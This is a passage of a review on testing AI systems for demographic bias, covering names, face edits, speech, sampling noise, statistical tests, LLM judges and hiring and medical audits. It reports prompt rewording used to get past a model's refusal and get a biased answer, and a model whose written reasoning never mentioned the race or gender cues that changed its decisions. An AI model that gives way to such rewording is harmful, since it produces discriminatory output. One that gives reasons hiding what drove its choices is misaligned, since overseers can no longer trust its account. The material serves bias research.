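A model can also rewrite a prompt until it gets an unsafe answer. In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026), a model has up to five attempts to do this, by making the prompt more direct or asking for differences between groups. The researchers kept only the 262 prompts that worked. This set is useful for testing a repair, but it can't show how often ordinary prompts would get an unsafe answer.

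### What a name signals

Many of these methods use a first name to signal race or sex, but a name also suggests age, class and national origin. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's list of African-American men's names includes Leroy, and their European-American list includes Josh. Replacing Leroy with Josh changes the apparent race, but also the apparent age, because Leroy sounds older. One of BiasFinder's split pairs for gender replaces Benedetto, an Italian man's name, with Elaisha, a rare woman's name that doesn't sound Italian.

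Averaging over many names reduces the influence of any one name, but it does not correct for other overall differences between the lists, such as one having rarer names.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six language models to choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence, and collected 300,000 answers. The models preferred names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and white, in decreasing order of effect. A test for race that compares common white names with rare Black names could therefore find a larger gap than one that matches the names for popularity. The preferences also varied greatly with the sentence. However, choosing a name for a blank differs from making a decision about a person, and a model may favour popular names simply because they are more common in text.

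People do not always interpret names as researchers expect. Before their CV experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped Jerome and Maurice because many people did not perceive these names as African-American, even though birth records showed that they were distinctively so. Yet Jerome is one of the ten African-American men's names in the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

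A survey can show what a name is likely to signal to an employer, but a language model learns associations from text and may connect a name such as Jerome with race even if most people don't. Testers can reduce this problem by using several names for each group, matching them for age and popularity, and checking whether the result holds with a different list. They can also state the attribute outright ("I am a Black woman"), though few people would write that in a loan application.

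### Editing a face

To test whether a program detects smiles equally well in men and women, a tester needs two pictures of what looks like the same smiling person, one male and one female. An image generator can make them. It works like LIMI's generator, but turns each list of numbers, *z*, into a face.

The tester generates many faces, labels them as male or female, and finds the direction *d* in the latent space that best separates the two groups. Moving a male face's latent vector *z* to *z* + *αd* makes the face look more female as *α* increases.

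Editing one attribute of a generated face usually changes other features too. If the women in the generator's training photographs tend to have longer hair and more make-up than the men, changing a face from male to female will also lengthen the hair and add make-up. A smile detector that fails on the edited picture may then be responding to lipstick rather than gender. *Position* (2026) notes that models infer protected attributes from visual cues as well as from names and hobbies, so even small unintended differences can matter.

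One way to limit this is to find the direction *h*, of length 1, along which hair gets longer, and remove it from *d*:

*d*′ = *d* − (*d* · *h*)*h*.

Moving along *d*′ should change the apparent sex while leaving hair length roughly the same. The tester can correct for make-up, age and other features in the same way, but has to think of them first. The correction also assumes that each feature changes along a straight line in the latent space, which is only approximately true.

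The tester can also restrict the edit to part of the picture, or ask people to compare the two faces and discard pairs that differ in other ways. As a control, the tester can lengthen a man's hair without changing his apparent sex. If this changes the program's answer as much as changing his apparent sex does, hair may be the cause. Deciding what to keep fixed raises again the dispute about whether sex can be changed without changing other traits. When an edit makes a man look like a woman, keeping his short hair produces an ordinary face, but keeping his beard produces an unusual one.

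Newer work relies more on general-purpose generators. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a language model to propose a person's counterpart in another group and refine it through repeated consistency checks. The method can extend to any kind of data with a suitable generator. But as with TabChange, the counterpart may also differ in ways that reflect stereotypes in the training data.

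For programs that generate pictures from text, the tester can change a word in the prompt. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) lists a study that uses metamorphic testing to reveal unfairness in these programs.

### Degrading a recording

A tester cannot easily alter a recording so that only the speaker's group changes. Synthetic voices are a poor substitute, because an error might come from an unconvincing accent rather than from how the system treats real speakers.

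*AequeVox* (2021) avoids the problem by changing the sound quality, not the speaker. It takes recordings from two groups, degrades them in eight ways, such as by adding noise, and compares how much the speech recogniser's errors increase. For example, noise might add 5 wrong words per hundred for native English speakers and 17 for non-native speakers. AequeVox reports a fairness violation when the difference exceeds a chosen threshold. The researchers also checked that people could still understand the degraded recordings.

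The tool does not need a correct transcript, because it can compare the recogniser's output before and after the degradation. But it can miss a gap that already exists in clear recordings. If a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for one group and 20% for another, and noise changes neither rate, the tool finds no difference in how noise affects the two groups. Such gaps have been large. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* describes a study in which leading recognisers made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers saying the same words.

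AequeVox reports that women's speech produced 528.5% more errors than men's, where an error is a fairness violation, not a misheard word. The datasets had only 4 to 32 clips, so a few unusual voices could have affected the result.

More recent work compares groups on larger collections of real recordings. In *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025) introduce a leaderboard that combines accuracy with a fairness score, using a Meta dataset that records speakers' demographic characteristics. Because these are group comparisons rather than paired tests, differences in what people said or how they recorded it can affect the gap between groups. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) warn that inconsistent methods in this field can lead to wrong conclusions, and recommend accounting for as many of the recorded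 variables as possible.

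## How are language models tested when their answers vary?

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get different answers, and the two prompts in a paired test can get different answers even when the protected attribute has no effect.

Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant with probability 0.7, regardless of race. A tester submits each application twice, once listing the applicant as Black and once as white. Either run could be the one that approves, so the two decisions differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If the tester counts every differing pair as a discriminatory input, the model will get a causal discrimination score of about 42%, even though race has no effect on its decisions.

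When a language model's answers vary between runs, a discriminatory input must be defined as one where changing the protected attribute changes the probability of a favourable output. Detecting such a change takes more than one pair of runs.

### The noise floor

Testers can run the same prompt repeatedly to measure how often a model's answers differ, a rate called the *noise floor*. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for a medical agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. For each of 16 invented patients, the agent ordered tests, read the results and made decisions such as whether to admit the patient.

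With nothing changed between runs, the main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. This floor was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker explained how the models ranked. A tester therefore has to measure the floor for each system and each kind of decision.

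Testers can reduce this variation by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are, to 0, so that it always picks the most probable token. This removed all disagreement between answers in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. Answers from a model they reached through a vendor's service still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Such services process many requests together, and the mix of requests can cause tiny rounding differences that change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable. Temperature 0 can also hide discrimination. If a model approves white applicants with probability 0.7 and Black applicants with probability 0.55 at a higher temperature, it would approve both every time at temperature 0.

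Taking the majority answer from five runs lowered the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, but voting changes the system being measured. With voting, approval rates of 70% and 65% become about 84% and 76%, which widens the gap between them. Rates of 10% and 5% become 0.9% and 0.1%, which nearly eliminates the gap.

Bellibatlu and colleagues show why a flip rate (the share of pairs that split) below the floor does not clear a model of discrimination. The expected flip rate equals the average of the two versions' floors plus the square of the difference between their probabilities. The table applies this formula to a model that approves white applicants with probability 0.7.

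| Approval probability for Black applicants | Split pairs | Splits favouring the white version | Splits favouring the Black version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.65 | 44% | 24.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.60 | 46% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.80 | 38% | 14% | 24% |

A gap of ten percentage points in approvals changes the flip rate by only four points. In the last row, the flip rate is below the 42% floor for the white version, even though the model favours Black applicants.

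### Counting which way pairs split

The last two columns of the table are more informative than the flip rate. If race has no effect, a split pair is equally likely to favour either version. If the approval probability is 0.7 for the white version and 0.65 for the Black one, a tester who runs 1,000 pairs should expect about 245 splits favouring the white version and 195 favouring the Black one. *McNemar's test* compares these counts with 440 tosses of a fair coin, which would give a result at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

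One run per version is enough for this test if the tester has many different applicants. But it can miss a model that favours one race in some cases and the other race in others, because the differences cancel out, as they do in the group discrimination score. Finding those cases requires repeated runs on each applicant.

The tester can also run each version many times and compare the approval rates. To distinguish 70% from 65%, the number of runs needed for each group is

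*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many runs.

A tester who controls the model's random-number generator may need far fewer pairs of runs. Starting both runs in a pair from the same *seed* gives them the same sequence of random numbers. If the lender's model approves an application whenever a random number falls below the approval probability, a fair model will treat both versions of the application alike every time. A model that approves one version with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.65 will give different decisions in 5% of pairs, always favouring the first version. Using the same seed helps less with long answers, because one different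 word can change everything after it.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, paired their runs by seed and reported the noise floor. They found no significant differences in the first of their two studies, but could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. Reporting the smallest gap a test could have detected keeps readers from taking a null result from a weak test as evidence that the model is fair.

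Comparing more than two groups introduces another error. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of six profiles that differed only in the name, which suggested one of three racial groups and one of two genders. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two runs of the same prompt. The gap across the six profiles was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

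Six random numbers usually spread out more than two do. For normally distributed noise, the spread is 2.25 times as large on average, which accounts for almost all of the apparent disparity. Morla and colleagues now compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six identical runs. They also run a permutation test within each set of six to check whether some groups consistently score higher.

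### Reading the probabilities

Some systems report the probability of each token. A tester can then read approval probabilities of 0.70 and 0.65 from one query per version, without sampling noise.

Measuring the probabilities a model assigns to its answers can uncover an effect that rarely changes the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave the model Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses and asked it to identify each person's profession. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a neutral rewording did. But making a biography female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 38%. For most of the biographies, the model gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of this size did not change its answer. The same shift would change more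 answers in a task with many close cases.

Many vendors do not provide these probabilities, which are also of little use when the answer is a page of advice. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to produce.

### Sensitivity to wording

Rerunning an identical prompt does not show how a model reacts to harmless changes in wording. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

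One recommendation is to compare each demographic change with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the tokens, because the size of an edit affects how often answers change. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%.

Yang and colleagues then re-examined an earlier study, which had found that models making triage decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only five of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five involved colourful language, not gender. Using only the noise floor for comparison would have given a different impression, because 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded it, but only two of those also exceeded the paraphrase baseline.

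This baseline shows whether a model is especially sensitive to gender, but gender can affect its decisions even if rewording affects them just as much. A woman who was refused but would have been approved as a man has a complaint even if rewording her application would also have helped. If changing the gender mostly favours men while paraphrases help and harm at random, testing the direction of the changes can reveal discrimination that comparing the two flip rates would miss. Paraphrases may also alter the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect.

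Test results also depend on the choice of demographic cue. Young and Matthews describe a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias. In another study they cite, asking for ratings instead of rankings changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

Some testers reword prompts to get past a model's safeguards. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) applied six metamorphic relations to 385 questions of the kind BiasAsker generates. Four add an opening sentence, one reverses the wording of the attribute, and one swaps the order of the groups. GPT-4o mini declined to answer whether men or women are lazier, but responded "I choose men" after the researchers added the sentence "Both men and women are portrayed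 as degraded."

The six models were 3.0% to 14.6% less resistant to bias on the reworded questions, which is good evidence that testing with only one wording can miss biased answers. A single example is weaker evidence because the model might have answered the original question differently on a second run. Adding a sentence about degradation may also change what the question seems to ask, although the researchers used another model to filter out rewordings that changed the meaning.

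### Deciding whether two texts match

When a model writes advice instead of approving or denying a request, the tester needs a new test oracle, the rule that decides whether a test passes. Requiring identical text doesn't work because the wording varies. METAL, an earlier testing framework, accepts two answers only if they are the same or one contains the other. Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to their own test data in *Meta-Fair*, and every pair of answers failed.

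CAFFE, the framework by Parziale and Catolino, uses a similarity threshold instead. The tester specifies the threshold, the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation and the model's settings. GPT-4o mini then generates pairs of prompts based on 1,508 examples from a dataset of stereotypes.

The choice of similarity measure largely determines the result. On a sample of 10,858 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, latent semantic analysis, which compares texts using patterns in which words occur together, marked 75% of GPT-4o mini's pairs and 93% of Llama 2's as failures. A measure based on BERT, an older language model, marked at most 6.3% of GPT-4o mini's pairs as failures. The researchers chose latent semantic analysis because it found the most "fairness bugs", but they had no human labels to show which failures were real. They also had no measure of how much answers to identical prompts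 differ, so many of the failures could be ordinary variation. They acknowledge that different answers may both be appropriate and leave the final judgement to the tester.

CAFFE's reported improvement of "up to 60%" over METAL does not establish that it detects discrimination better, because the two frameworks used different prompts and different rules for failure. On toxic-language detection, CAFFE counted 94% of Llama 2's pairs as failures, compared with about 32% in METAL's published results. On question answering, both counted about 92% as failures.

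Another option is to run a sentiment or toxicity classifier on each answer and compare the average scores. This turns free text into numbers that standard statistical tests can handle, but the classifier may itself be biased, like most of the sentiment systems that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested. Such a classifier could give different scores to two letters that differ only in "son" and "daughter". Replacing those words with a neutral one before scoring helps. Even an unbiased sentiment classifier would miss the discrimination if a model recommended medical school to a man and nursing school to an equally qualified woman in equally positive terms.

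### A second model as judge

Testers can use a language model to check both answers for bias. Meta-Fair does this for 10 of its 14 metamorphic relations and uses simpler rules for the other 4. For example, when a model rates the reliability of a homeless person and a landlord from 1 to 5, the test fails if the ratings differ by at least 3.

Romero-Arjona and colleagues checked nine possible judges against human labels for 470 pairs. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, had an F1 score of 0.77, and a vote among three models raised this only to 0.79. On the seven relations that compare two answers, judges given both answers caught 83% of the biased cases on average, compared with 40% for judges given only one. But judges given both also flagged harmless differences, so only 58% of the cases they flagged were biased, compared with 74% for judges given one.

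The researchers ran 3,350 tests on each of 11 models and used Llama 3.3 to judge the results. It flagged 29% of them overall, from 21% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 47% for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Failure rates varied even more by question type. Sentence completions, such as what a child from a poor family would dream of becoming, failed 85% of the time, while the reliability ratings and similar scores failed 3% of the time. A framework's overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on its mix of questions.

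Two people reviewed 670 flagged results, and the researchers report that 92% were correct. The 92% excludes 86 tests with unsuitable prompts or unusable answers. Before discussing their disagreements, both reviewers labelled 533 of the 670, or about 80%, as biased. The review covered only flagged results, so it cannot measure how much bias the judge missed.

The share of a judge's flags that are correct also depends on how common bias is. Suppose a judge catches 80% of biased pairs and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones. If 5% of all pairs are biased, about 70% of its flags will be wrong. A judge may also share the tested model's stereotypes, or react differently to the same pair of answers depending on which groups they mention. Hiding or swapping the group labels can expose these different reactions, but human reviewers are still needed to detect shared stereotypes.

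Romero-Arjona and colleagues ran 134 tests ten times on each model and found that verdicts varied most for open-ended questions and least for numerical ratings. To reduce this variation, they ask the model in some of their relations for a ranked list, or ask it a yes-or-no question, such as whether its answer about a "bisexual software developer" would also suit a software developer in general. The yes-or-no questions gave much steadier verdicts, but the ranked lists varied almost as much as ordinary open-ended answers.

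### Retrieval systems and agents

Many products search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A demographic cue can affect both which documents the system finds and how the model responds to them.

Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three small models on sentiment analysis. They made 21 versions of each of 100 texts, each adding a different cue about race, gender, sexual orientation or age. For every version, the system retrieved four comments from a collection of about 140,000, some of them toxic. The number of toxic comments retrieved changed in 28.5% of the 2,100 pairs of original and altered texts. The final sentiment label changed in 18% to 33% of pairs, depending on the model.

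Sampling noise cannot explain the changes in retrieval, because the search always returns the same comments for the same text. But adding any words to a search can change its results, so the 28.5% should be compared with the result for neutral additions of similar length. Race cues accounted for nearly half of the changes at both stages, though that share depends on how many of the 21 cues concerned race.

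Oliveira and colleagues take the similar pattern at both stages as evidence that retrieval causes most of the changes in the final labels. The cues could also have influenced the models directly. Giving a model the same four comments for both versions of a text would separate the two effects.

Bellibatlu and colleagues built a similar control into their medical agent. Any test the agent orders for a given patient returns the same result, whatever the patient's described race or sex. But if the agent orders a scan when the patient is described as a man but not as a woman, its later decisions will be based on different information. They treat this as a way for discrimination to spread through the task, so they include its effects in the measurement. Because later decisions depend on earlier ones, the noise floor for a late decision also includes random differences from earlier steps.

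So far, they have measured the agent's noise floor but have not estimated how much it discriminates. AgentFairBench does estimate disparities, in 7,909 decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage, but its "agents" are simpler. Each decision comes from a single call to the model and no tools run, although some prompts ask the model to reason step by step, imagine a panel discussion or request more information.

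## What have paired tests found in language models' decisions?

Researchers have found differences by race and gender in the decisions of many language models. Some models preferred white or male candidates, others preferred Black or female ones, and some recent tests detected no difference. Most of this research concerns hiring, where researchers can copy the design of the CV experiments on human employers and compare the results.

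### The first large tests

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 yes-or-no questions about 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage, a rental application or a job offer. A language model wrote the questions, each with a paragraph about the person. For each decision, the researchers filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts in total. They recorded the probability Claude gave to "yes" for each prompt.

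Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women and non-binary people than for men, and for each non-white group than for white people. It was less likely to answer yes for people over 60 than for younger people. When a name conveyed race and gender, the racial preferences were much smaller, and the preference for Black names was not statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or telling it to ignore demographic details, cut the average difference to about 0.15 in log-odds, enough to move a probability of 50% to 54%.

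*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two of the 70 questions were reversed. "Yes" was meant to be the good outcome for the person, but in these two it meant blocking someone's calls or suspending their account. Human raters had checked only 29 of the 70 questions. Two reversed questions are too few to explain a preference that appeared across most of the others.

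A year later, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) reported nearly the opposite in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. They put different names at the top of 554 real CVs, compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the best-matching 10% for each job.

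Testing three models on nine occupations gave 27 tests for race and 27 for gender. The models selected white names significantly more often in 85.1% of the race tests. They selected men more often in 51.9% of the gender tests and women in 11.1%. White men did better than Black men in every test. These percentages are shares of tests, not candidates, so they don't show how large the differences were.

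In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a CV and a transcript of interview answers. They made eight versions of every application by changing the name, pronouns and other signals of race and gender, and had eight models rate each version from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white ones.

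When rating the original applications, GPT-3.5 gave the top rating more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to white ones, but it more often gave white applicants a rating of at least 4. The apparent direction of bias therefore depended on the cutoff, and either gap could have come from real differences in qualifications, so the researchers needed the altered versions.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. They assigned names, work experience, education and skills at random and compared averages instead of pairs. Black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer accepted everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely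 to pass than white men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

A test that compared only Black and white candidates would have nearly missed this, because the overall racial difference was just 0.07 points. The team later added four models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that all five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

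### One model, different answers

GPT-3.5 appears in enough studies to show that the choice of model cannot explain all the disagreement. Two more of them date from 2026.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave models 24,024 pairs of short candidate profiles for real entry-level jobs. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, and the model had to say yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. GPT-3.5 accepted only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443.

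In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

| Study | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Minority candidates higher | Women higher |
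| An and colleagues | Score invented CVs from 0 to 100 | Black men lower than white men, Black women higher | Women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no to an interview | White candidates ahead by 2.12 percentage points | Men ahead by 1.92 percentage points |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Less consistent across models than gender | Men higher |

The difference in tasks may explain much of this. A model can plausibly rate a woman's application more highly and still predict a lower salary for her, because women's salaries are lower in much of the text it learned from. But the studies also used different CVs, names and prompts, and perhaps different releases of GPT-3.5. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of CV screening that reached conflicting results even though they tested the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One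 found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

The salary study also changed more than gender. A female version might describe the candidate as "understanding" and a "people manager", and the male version as "technical" and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 CVs, changing only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still gave men higher estimates when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. Where the gap was still detectable, it was a third to three-fifths of its original size.

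In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about another person, in tasks such as negotiating the price of a car. Names associated with Black women received the least favourable outcomes, although the same group received the highest scores in the CV-scoring study.

### Separating names, format and wording

Researchers have to change one part of a test and keep the rest the same to find out whether that part matters. Wilson and Caliskan did this with names. Their white names were about 5.5 times as common as their Black male names in a large collection of text, roughly in line with the American population. When they replaced the white names with others as rare as the Black ones, the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The result with the original names may therefore be due as much to how common the names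 were as to the race they suggested. An employer using such a model would still select fewer people with rare names, many of them Black.

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models that were current in September 2026, using the same profiles for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings.

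The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between a minority group and white applicants after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than white names on the five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. In the rankings, candidates listed first gained about 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial group gained or lost.

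Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, which the charity study may not have done, so forcing a model to choose between equal candidates could still affect the results. The models always tied four applications that differed only in name, and they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. Because these ties gave no information about the effect of race, the researchers relied on rankings that mixed candidates of different quality.

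Rewording the question has usually changed the size of the gap between groups more than its direction. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their questions as lists, emotional appeals and sloppy notes. The emotional versions produced larger differences and the formal lists smaller ones, but the same groups still did better.

The conclusion of a paired test can depend on which version is chosen for comparison. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares CVs that carry Black, Hispanic or white names with a copy that has no name. One Gemini model rated a weak CV lower with a name from any of the three groups than with no name. A tester who had compared only Black names with the nameless copy might have mistaken this for racial discrimination.

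### Does the direction change with newer models?

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, favoured white candidates, but none of the 13 later models did so significantly. Seven of the later models favoured Black candidates by between 0.6 and 3.0 percentage points. Another two did by about 0.4 points, which is significant only before correcting for the number of models. Ten of the 12 later models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

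Results from one model are weak evidence about a whole generation of models. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured non-white people in Tamkin and colleagues' questions. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found significant bias against men in at least one industry in seven of ten models, so a preference for women was already common by mid-2024.

Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model answers, is a more likely cause than age. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of their study, Gaebler and colleagues suggest that efforts to correct bias at this stage produced the preference for women and minorities. Tamkin and colleagues had similarly guessed that examples meant to counter racism and sexism may have taught the model to treat some groups more favourably in general, or that the people who rated its answers may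 have had unusual preferences. Nobody has confirmed either explanation by training otherwise identical models with and without these examples.

The newest results are closer to neutral. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender in Gao and colleagues' test. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring questions, the five models shortlisted Black and white names at rates that differed by only 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error reaching no further than half a point. Developers also publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, one of the five, Anthropic reports that the model performs much like its predecessors on prompts about "bias and integrity". An employer cannot tell from that summary whether the model would treat two matched applicants alike.

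All these near-neutral results come from short prompts, which may be a serious limitation.

### What realistic detail changes

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with a simple prompt that asked a model to screen a candidate and included one of four warnings against discrimination. Four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) appeared to pass these tests, with racial gaps of less than about two percentage points.

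The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. They kept the candidates and warnings the same. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, gaps reached about 12 points when averaged over the four warnings, and 15 for particular combinations of model, warning and context. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

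The details interacted in ways that were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap that the Meta description had created, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. (For this last step, the researchers had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) The gaps remained about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, an obvious possible cause.

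The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when signals of race or gender changed, but never mentioned either in its written reasoning. Removing names would not reliably fix this, since models also favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups at the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those in groups at Georgetown and Emory. College may signal more than race, but this preference is in the same direction as the one found for names.

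Part of the increase might come from the extra detail making more of the decisions close. A half-unit drop in log-odds lowers a probability of 50% to 38%, but lowers 95% only to 92%. The model could therefore have had a slight preference all along, with little effect on easy decisions until the stricter prompt made more of them close, though applicants face the larger gap either way.

Context does not always have this effect. Gaebler and colleagues found much the same pattern in GPT-3.5 when they removed the interview transcripts or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. An and colleagues added full job advertisements to their prompts, and the results changed little. Gao and colleagues named a real firm and location in their prompts, yet no racial gap exceeded about three points, which suggests that a company's name is not enough by itself to have this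 effect. Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions.

The effect of a job advertisement's wording can depend on the applicant's race. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models played job seekers and rated their interest in a job from 1 to 10. When the wording contained coded signals of exclusion, the Black personas gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8, while men and women of the same race differed by at most 0.16.

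If a test with a bare prompt finds no discrimination, that is weak evidence about a system that uses a longer prompt. The neutral results for the five models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study come from tests with short instructions, and with reasoning switched off wherever the vendor allowed it. To test a hiring system, the tester needs the employer's instructions, company description and selection rate, and has to repeat the test when any of them changes. A gap found with a bare prompt may also shrink or grow in use, so it too needs checking in the setting where the model is used.

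### Comparison with human employers

Gao and colleagues copied a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. As Keita and colleagues note, Kline, Rose and Walters reported in 2022 that distinctively Black names reduced employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues instead use 1.6 points, the gap when comparing similar jobs at the same employer. GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points is about as large as the human one. The largest gap among the later models, 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B, favours Black candidates.

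Percentage points can make the gaps in employers' and models' decisions look more alike than they are. In the 2004 experiment, employers called back so few people that a 3.2-point gap meant 50% more callbacks for white-sounding names. In the study by An and colleagues, about 35% of candidates passed, so a 1.4-point penalty lowered Black men's chances of passing by roughly 4%. The models also assessed every profile they received, whereas some employers may not have read the application.

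A small gap in a model can still affect many people, because one model may screen candidates for thousands of employers. VoxDev's article estimates that GPT-3.5's preferences could affect 150,000 Black men and about a million women in the United States. The estimate extends one model's results at one cutoff to the country's entry-level jobs, so it illustrates the possible scale rather than counting actual cases.

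### Medicine, lending and housing

Paired tests of medical decisions have produced results as inconsistent as those of hiring decisions. In the second of their two studies of pain treatment, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. None of the 1,386 comparisons between a patient group and white men was statistically significant after correction. The choice of model mattered far more. One configuration gave the same white male patient the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers, while another did so in 93%.

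According to Young and Matthews's review, earlier research had found racial and gender differences in pain treatment with GPT-2 and GPT-3, but not with GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real hospital cases. In one emergency department study, human doctors gave an opioid to 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain. Young and Matthews's first study could have missed an 11-point gap like this, because it could not rule out gaps of about 20 points in opioid decisions.

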